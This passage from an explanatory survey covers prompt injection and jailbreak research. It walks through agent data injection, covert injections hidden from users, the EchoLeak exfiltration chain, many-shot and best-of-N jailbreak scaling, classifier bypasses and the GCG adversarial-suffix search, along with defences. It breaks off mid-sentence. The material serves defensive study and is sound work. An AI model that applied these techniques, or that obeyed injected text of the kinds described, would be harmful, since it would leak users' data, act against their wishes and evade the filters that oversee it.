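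### Attacks that contain no instruction

Even a model that never followed instructions from an untrusted source could still act on false data from one. Choi, Kim and colleagues call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the subject and body. The agent may use the address to decide whom to trust. But the model receives everything as one piece of text, in which punctuation and field names show where each part ends. Suppose an attacker writes an email whose body includes what looks like the end of that email and the start of another from the user's colleague Alice. An ordinary program would parse this as one email, but the model may generate its next step as if there were two and Alice had written the second.

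Choi and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of attack in two formulas. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which is always part of U. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output.

Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

Data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

An instruction injection makes the model act as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. After a data injection, the model still works on the user's task but uses the attacker's text as if it were trustworthy data.

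The method resembles SQL injection, in which a quotation mark ends a name too early. A database follows exact rules, so a program can make a quotation mark harmless by putting a backslash in front of it. But Choi and colleagues found that models often treat a quotation mark as the end of a field even with the backslash, so the attacker's punctuation only has to look roughly right.

Some browser agents give the model a plain-text list of what is on the page, with a number for each button. On a shop's website, an attacker could post a product review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the number that belongs to "Buy Now". When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model clicks that number to see the rest of the text, and the application buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation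 before clicking, but didn't identify the button. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each button a random code that an attacker can't predict.

Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asks the agent to apply a fix for a software problem, but only if the project's maintainer recommended it. A stranger posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, with a command to run. In the other, a stranger proposes a change to the code and includes in the description a forged record of the agent fetching the change and finding it harmless. The agent then accepts the real change without looking at it. All three agents ask for approval before they run a command, but the explanation they show the user is based on the same forged data.

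These attacks exploit an agent's failure to separate trusted data from untrusted data, whereas vendors' filters and training against injection mostly try to separate instructions from data. In tests with several recent defences, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50%. The random codes in Atlas are more encouraging because they stop the attack on buttons without the model having to recognise it.

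### What the user sees

The user's last chance to notice an injection is often the agent's final reply. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) divided successful injections into overt ones, which the reply reveals, and covert ones, which it doesn't. The ordinary attack success rate counts both. The study used AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated bank accounts, workplace chats and other services, and had another model judge whether each reply revealed the attack.

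Lee and colleagues then examined 2,087 successful injections to see what the agent had done just before it replied. In 71% of the overt cases, it had replied straight after carrying out the attacker's task. In 68% of the covert cases, it had returned to the user's task before replying. They explain that the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. But about three in ten cases of each kind didn't fit this pattern, so the order of actions is only part of the explanation.

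An attacker can exploit this pattern by adding text that tells the agent to return to the user's task after finishing the attacker's. When Lee and colleagues tested this on four models, it raised the share of scenarios that ended in a covert success by 4 to 12 percentage points over the best earlier attack.

A covert attack doesn't appear in the agent's reply, but it would still appear in a log of the tool calls. However, many people use an agent so that they don't have to check such logs.

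### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for whether an injection could steal data. The attacker needs an agent with

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, and
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant can read the user's mailbox, including messages from strangers, and can send mail. The theft requires access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. If the assistant read only the user's own notes, an attacker couldn't plant instructions for it, and if it couldn't contact anyone outside, the attacker couldn't receive the data.

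An agent can meet the third condition without a tool for sending messages. A web address can contain data, so an attacker can steal a password by getting the agent to request a page from the attacker's server with the password in the address. A link or picture in the agent's reply can leak the password in the same way.

Users can also create the combination without realising it. A tool that reads a mailbox and a tool that fetches web pages may come from different companies and each seem reasonable, but an agent with both meets all three conditions.

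The test covers only data theft. In the "Buy Now" button attack, the agent spent the user's money without reading or sending out any private data. An injection that deletes files doesn't need a way to send data out either.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and company files. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) published their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed each step in *EchoLeak*.

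The attacker could not use Copilot and could only email an employee. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but later had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with internal files. The attack then had to get past several safeguards.

Microsoft ran a filter to detect injections in incoming content. The researchers' email was phrased as an ordinary business request to the employee who received it, and the filter let it through. The email also asked that any answer omit the source of the request, so the employee would see no mention of the email.

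Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack needed another way to get data out. The injected text made the model include a link in its answer, with confidential data in the link's address. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, a link's address can go right after the link's words or on a separate line further down. Microsoft's software removed external links only when the address came right after the words.

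The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with a picture, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays the answer. But the browser could only load pictures from a list of allowed sites, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.

The list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives. The researchers set the picture's address to a Teams address that contained the attacker's address. The browser contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server, and the confidential data appeared in that server's logs.

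Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US government's vulnerability database is 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Only the first part of this attack relied on a weakness of language models. The incomplete link remover and the overly permissive Teams service were ordinary software flaws. Closing the route through Teams would have stopped the automatic leak even if every injection had got past the filter. Reddy and Gujral also recommend wrapping outside text in labels that tell the model not to obey it. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that such labels would often fail against an attacker who writes in the right style.

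EchoLeak was less new than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a product in real use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher discovered in February 2024. That attack also began with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, then put the data into a link in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs found EchoLeak. Unlike the earlier attack, EchoLeak didn't require anyone to click. Willison described it as an extended version of attacks that had already turned up in a dozen products.

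### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers kept finding such flaws in 2026. Harper (2026), in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, describes how a web page can present an agent with a game it can win only by breaking its own safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports four attacks on agents by four research teams within about ten days in July and argues that they share one underlying flaw.

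One of the four doesn't fit that description very well, because the flaw was a missing check in ordinary code. The security company Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome started built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. The flaw was more dangerous because Claude for Chrome was an agent with access to a mailbox, especially if the user had let it act without asking.

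All of these were demonstrations, and it is harder to find out what criminals do. Google searched for injections in an archive of the public web, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business in AI summaries or keep AI agents away. One site's injection was meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

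This search could find only familiar phrases on public pages. It didn't cover email or most social media, and it couldn't show whether any agent obeyed the instructions on those pages.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has a more alarmed tone and says that attackers are now actively using indirect injection. Its main example is a page from December 2025 that advertised military glasses with a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The scam was real, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a trick working on an advertisement checker in actual use. It also acknowledges that defenders can rarely see which injections succeed.

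In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The same month, the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing and selling injection tools on closed forums (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The advertisements show that sellers expect criminals to pay for such attacks, but not how often the attacks work.

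## Why safety-trained models can still be jailbroken

During pretraining, a chatbot's model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely, but the model can usually still produce them, and a jailbreak is a way of getting it to do so.

### Competing aims and uneven coverage

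Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still start from.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Training rewards a model for being safe, but also for following instructions and for continuing text plausibly, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker asks for something harmful and adds a harmless-looking instruction to open the reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model writes the phrase because training discourages it from refusing harmless instructions. It then answers the request because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in the text it learned from. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

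The other cause is mismatched generalisation: safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, presumably because its pretraining data contained plenty of it. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64, and the model often followed encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English. Attackers can exploit the same gap with ciphers, translations and unusual output formats.

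Wei and colleagues used the two proposed causes to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on all 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and on over 96% of requests when the team added a larger set. An on-topic answer counted as a success even if it was inaccurate. These results are good evidence that both causes are real, but they don't rule out others.

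They also predicted that bigger models wouldn't solve the problem, because size doesn't change what training rewards and a bigger model may learn to understand more kinds of input that safety training doesn't cover. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supports this. The report compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

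Later work has refined the second cause more than the first. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested it by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, and found that the combinations succeeded. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the part of a model's training they exploit. It still calls the two causes a hypothesis and says that researchers don't sufficiently understand why particular attacks work.

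Better training does help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques. Wei and colleagues had written that jailbreaks may be inherent to the safety training methods of 2023, and a gain this large suggests that later methods leave models less vulnerable. But OpenAI chose the attacks in the test, and attackers will try others.

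### Many examples in one prompt

A model can learn a task from examples in its context window without any further training. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the window with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real question at the end. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits the discovery to Anil and colleagues, who published it in 2024, and replicates their main result on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. If P(n) is the probability of the harmful response after n examples, then

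−log P(n) ≈ C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of examples by ten always shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

Suppose, with made-up values, that C is 10 and α is 0.5. The probability of the harmful response is then about 1 in 22,000 with one example, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256. Similarly, attacks in the 2024 experiments never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256, so a tester who tried only short prompts would have missed the problem.

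The same kind of law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples. This makes the attack hard to prevent, because a model that ignored the examples in its prompt would be less useful. Longer context windows have also given attackers more room for examples. Llama 2 could take only 4,096 tokens, while some current models take a million.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) argues that the harmful examples in a many-shot jailbreak affect the model much as extra training would, and suggests countering them by adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt.

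### Many variations of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a cruder method. A program takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random and sends the result to the model. It repeats this with new variations until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made N tries. The team ran this on 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand.

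Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain form, 41% with up to 100 variations of each, and 78% with up to 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%, and GPT-4o reached 89%. On GPT-4o, 100 variations per request cost $9 in total and succeeded for half the requests.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed another power law:

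−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after 100 and 10,000 tries, give rough estimates of the constants, about 3.2 for a and 0.28 for b. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries on each model and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

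These curves rise much more slowly than they would if every request were equally hard. In that case, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would mean that each try had about a 0.5% chance, and 1,000 tries would succeed over 99% of the time. In fact some requests get through almost at once and others hold out for thousands of tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, starts from this variation. With one answer per variation, Biroli's formula for the success rate is

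ASR(N) = 1 − average over requests of (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that a random variation of a given request works. For large N, the result depends mostly on how many requests have a very small p.

Biroli argues that the exponent b drifts upwards as N grows, so the curve isn't really a power law. If so, a fixed power law would underestimate the success of an attacker who tries many variations. This is consistent with the earlier study, whose forecasts were too low for the models that the attack broke most often. Biroli's model used results from up to 100 variations to predict success after 10,000. But the tests covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which someone attacking a commercial chatbot can't do.

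The tries also have to differ. If a model always picks the most likely token, sending it the same text 10,000 times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries were different. The choice of variations matters too. On GPT-4o, trying 500 random variations of each request succeeded for 56% of requests, 22 times as many as sending the plain request 500 times.

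### Tests that stop after a fixed number of tries

A test that stops after 100 tries can miss much of the risk, because the attack success rate is still rising at that point. Such a test would have found a success rate of 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an attacker making 10,000 tries would have reached almost twice that. A result of 0% after a single try is even less informative, as the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show. Testers can do better by reporting the success rate after several different numbers of tries and extrapolating. This seems to work up to about ten times as many tries as they made, and further in Biroli's experiments.

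But the extrapolation holds only for the attack that produced the curve. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variations with many-shot prompts, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

It is less clear how steep the curves are for current models. The commercial models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and Biroli's are small. The networking company Cisco provided indirect evidence in 2026 by comparing single messages with conversations in which the attacker adapts over several turns. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, though it fell for three models from Amazon. So extra effort still helps attackers against most newer models, but a longer conversation isn't the same as more random tries, and the 2024 constants shouldn't be applied to models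 released since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes the attacker's budget into account in its jailbreak tests, and warns that the results vary more when the budget is high.

### Making jailbreaks expensive

Even if some jailbreak will always exist, a defender can make it too hard for most attackers to find. This is the best reply to the claim that an attacker needs only one success, and Anthropic has published the most work on this approach.

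In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They were mainly worried about novices making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A novice would need correct answers at many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a single harmful answer wouldn't be much use.

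Their defence begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits high-school chemistry, for instance, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training generates questions and answers of both kinds. The team then translates and rewords them, disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and trains two filters on the results. One filter checks the user's input, and the other rates the answer after every token and can cut it off partway through.

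Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One entry that appeared to succeed had exploited an ordinary software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

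The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version faced only automated attacks, since the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype.

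People later found universal jailbreaks for this kind of system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four, which took 27 hours each on average. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the question.

The new design therefore uses a filter that reads the answer together with the question. The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The new filter had 2 in 226,000, and the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. Luck could explain some of the difference in failure rates, because even at the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce two or fewer failures about one time in five. A later version had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

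Reading every exchange this way takes a lot of computation, so the final system starts with a probe that needs little, because it uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger filter. The system used a fortieth of the computation of the first question-and-answer filter and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in full detail.

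The bounty programme didn't attract every kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

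Jailbreaks can get past a filter with little loss in the quality of the model's answers, although defenders had hoped that the disguises required would make the answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92–100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest filter on three Claude models and reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%. Two of the attacks on Anthropic's older filters had a larger effect, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

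### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system covered by its trends report. However, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a method that was already public, whereas the later model required a new one. The longer time therefore reflects the work of discovering a jailbreak. Anyone who obtains a finished one can get answers much faster, at least until the company blocks it.

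In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

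*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of jailbreaking four models on chemical, biological and cyber requests. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The GPT-5.6 result is consistent with the institute's, because the institute's attacks came before launch and OpenAI had since fixed them. The $14,000 estimate is a lower bound that covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried.

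Companies can make jailbreaks take far more effort, and some have. This doesn't necessarily protect the public from someone who wants dangerous information, because that person can use whichever model is easiest to break. Someone who wants to hijack a particular person's email assistant, however, has to break the model it runs on.

### Forbidden topics and conditional permissions

The strongest defences cover only a few topics. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Much of the gap exists because companies have put more effort into defending some topics than others. The institute also suggests that a topic with few legitimate uses, such as purifying a restricted chemical, may be easier to defend because a filter can block doubtful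 requests without getting in many people's way.

Cybersecurity is harder, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask the same question. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, but acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users. The company lets those users retry their requests on a less capable model.

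Misuse of an agent's permissions is even harder to filter than harmful text. A filter can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But the email assistant's call to forward a message looks the same whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. A filter that also reads the user's request has a better chance of telling the two apart, but it has to infer what a vague request was meant to cover. A ban on forwarding mail would be easy to enforce, but it would also block the forwarding that the user wants.

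Stealing a day's email through an assistant is also easier than getting useful help with a weapon, because the thief needs the assistant to make only one mistake. Anthropic's testers counted a jailbreak as a serious failure only if it answered more than five of eight questions in enough detail. People who attacked the 2025 prototype did extract some harmful information, but Sharma and colleagues could reasonably regard that as tolerable, since a would-be weapon maker needs many reliable answers.

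## Adversarial suffixes found by computer search

An adversarial suffix is a string that a program appends to a request to make the model comply. The program searches for one by measuring how close each try came to working and building the next try on the best one so far. This can work much better than trying random variations, which don't use the results of earlier tries. Many of these suffixes are jumbles of word fragments and punctuation that nobody would think of typing.

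Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG needs the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an attacker can run it only on models whose weights are public or stolen.

### How the search works

The search needs a score that improves gradually. GCG uses the probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. As with the jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues studied, a model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. If x is the request plus the suffix, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the agreeing opening, the program tries to minimise the loss

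L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(t_i | x, t₁ … t_{i−1})

A loss of 4.6 means that the opening has a probability of 1%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. The opening restates the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone more likely without helping the attacker, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

Tokens are discrete, so there is nothing halfway between two of them, and it isn't obvious how calculus could help to choose one. The trick is in how a model reads a token. It represents the token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's own entry and 0 everywhere else, and then multiplies the list by a table of numbers. The multiplication works just as well with fractions. The program can therefore compute the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at each entry, meaning how the loss would start to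 change if a little of some other token were mixed in. If g_v is the slope for token v and g_c the slope for the current token c, then swapping c for v changes the loss by roughly

g_v − g_c

This estimate can be badly wrong because the slope is reliable only for very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist possible swaps. With the paper's settings, the search goes as follows.

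1. Start with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the slopes and shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for 500 rounds.

To find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, the program sums the losses for 25 requests. It starts with one request and includes the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also sum the losses across several models.

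### A quarter of a million trials

The Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

32,000^20 ≈ 10^90.

GCG tests 500 × 512 = 256,000 of them, or about one in every 5 × 10^84.

GCG can succeed with so few tests because it improves the suffix one token at a time. If each token affected the loss independently of the others, the program could find the best token for each position separately, and 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 tests would find the best of all 10^90 suffixes. A combination lock that clicked whenever one dial was right would be easy to open for the same reason. In practice, each token's effect depends on the others, so GCG isn't guaranteed to find the best suffix, but the attacker only needs one that is good enough.

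The huge number of possible inputs therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can tell a near miss from a complete failure, but it is a serious obstacle for a tester who picks suffixes at random. Nobody knows what share of suffixes work, but if it were one in a billion, 256,000 random picks would have about a 0.03% chance of including one that works. A tester who has the model's weights can run the same search as the attacker.

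Random testing can still sometimes work, as the best-of-N experiments and *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) both found. But the random changes in those tests left the request readable, whereas a random suffix has to match one of the rare strings that alter the model's behaviour.

GCG also depends less on gradients than its name suggests. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran the search on 50 examples with the gradient shortlist and again with randomly chosen swaps, keeping the 500 rounds and 512 candidates. Averaged over several starting points, neither version did noticeably better. The search works mostly by testing candidates and keeping the best, which requires only the loss. An attacker who can't see a model's weights may therefore still be able to run the search if they can learn how likely the model is to produce certain tokens.

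### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

Zou and colleagues first attacked two open chat models. After a search on 25 requests, a single suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. An earlier method that also used gradients, but considered only one position in each round, worked on 98% for Vicuna and 35% for Llama-2.

They then tried suffixes from open models on commercial ones, using 388 requests. This attracted much more attention, because the attacker had no access to the commercial models' weights. The middle column gives the success rate of one suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models. The last column counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked on it.

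| Model | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM-2, a Google model, slightly overstate the attack's success rate because an attempt counted as a success if any of eight replies was harmful.

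These numbers are now out of date, and even in 2023 they were a poor basis for generalising. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it was partly a copy of one of the targets, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5. They also noticed that the attack worked less well on the newer models. Longer searches didn't always help, because the suffixes eventually became too specialised to the models used to find them and transferred less well to others.

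*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes transfer better when they push a model's activations further away from its "refusal direction", which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. The researchers used this finding to design stronger attacks.

Such figures also depend on how researchers count successes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the procedure of Zou and colleagues and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry". A reply that agreed and then rambled would count as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that phrase checks like this consistently give higher success rates than a model that judges the meaning of the whole reply.

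### Filtering out gibberish

An obvious defence is to block text that doesn't look like language. Perplexity measures how much a text of n tokens surprises a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(x_i | x₁ … x_{i−1}))

A perplexity of 1,000 means that predicting each token was on average as hard as picking the right one from 1,000 equally likely tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences, reports that the developers of one perplexity filter found that nearly 90% of GCG suffixes scored above 1,000. A filter can also score a text in short windows, so a long stretch of ordinary prose doesn't hide a short burst of gibberish.

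This defense works until the attacker accounts for the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) modified a random-swap search to discard every candidate the filter would block. The search still broke Llama 2 7B. The researchers had set the filter to let through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. A stricter filter would have been harder to pass but would also have blocked more ordinary prompts.

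Other searches produce fairly natural text from the start. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions. The attack succeeded 30.4% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B protected by a perplexity filter, with eight suffixes to try on each request.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google describes testing a perplexity filter on emails that its Gemini models retrieved. The filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. Google also warns that code, mathematics and web addresses naturally have high perplexity. Ordinary email contains plenty of such text.

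### Adding noise and taking a vote

Small random changes can disable GCG suffixes. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or overwriting a stretch that long, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority result.

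Let α be the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy. With an odd number of copies N, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

Σ C(N, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(N−j), summed over j from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. With 11 copies and an α of 0.8, the vote stops the attack 98.8% of the time. But if α is 0.4, it does so only about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever the typical copy does, so the defence depends on the attack being fragile. A jailbreak written in plain English usually still makes sense with a few typing errors.

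SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, which assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the suffix always destroys the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing some altered copies to get through, which makes the guarantee more believable. The paper still assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies, but acknowledges that an attacker could in theory do so by practising on another model.

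### A guarantee for every suffix

A second method, erase-and-check, gives a stronger guarantee. It assumes that no suffix has more than 20 tokens. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the defence will block it with any of the 10^90 possible suffixes.

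This is the same kind of argument as the proof for the adder circuit, where a few checks cover an enormous number of inputs. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives a certified accuracy of 92% for one version of the filter and 99% for another. Those figures are how often the filter catches harmful requests without suffixes, and the guarantee extends them to the same requests with suffixes.

The guarantee covers added tokens up to the chosen length, in the places the defender has allowed for. The number of checks grows quickly as the defender allows for more places. If an added block of up to 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the defender needs 1,811 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens through the prompt, there are more than 10^20 combinations to check. The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request, because deleting tokens won't restore the original wording.

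It also does little to protect the email assistant, because removing the suffix leaves an ordinary-looking instruction to forward mail, which a safety filter would not normally block.

### Triggers that hijack an agent

Someone who plants an injection in a document usually doesn't know what the user will ask. The application may also cut the document into pieces and show the model only those that seem relevant to the question. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, adapted GCG to these conditions. Their program searches for a trigger, typically 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 5 after it, that makes the model treat the instruction as its task. Ideally,

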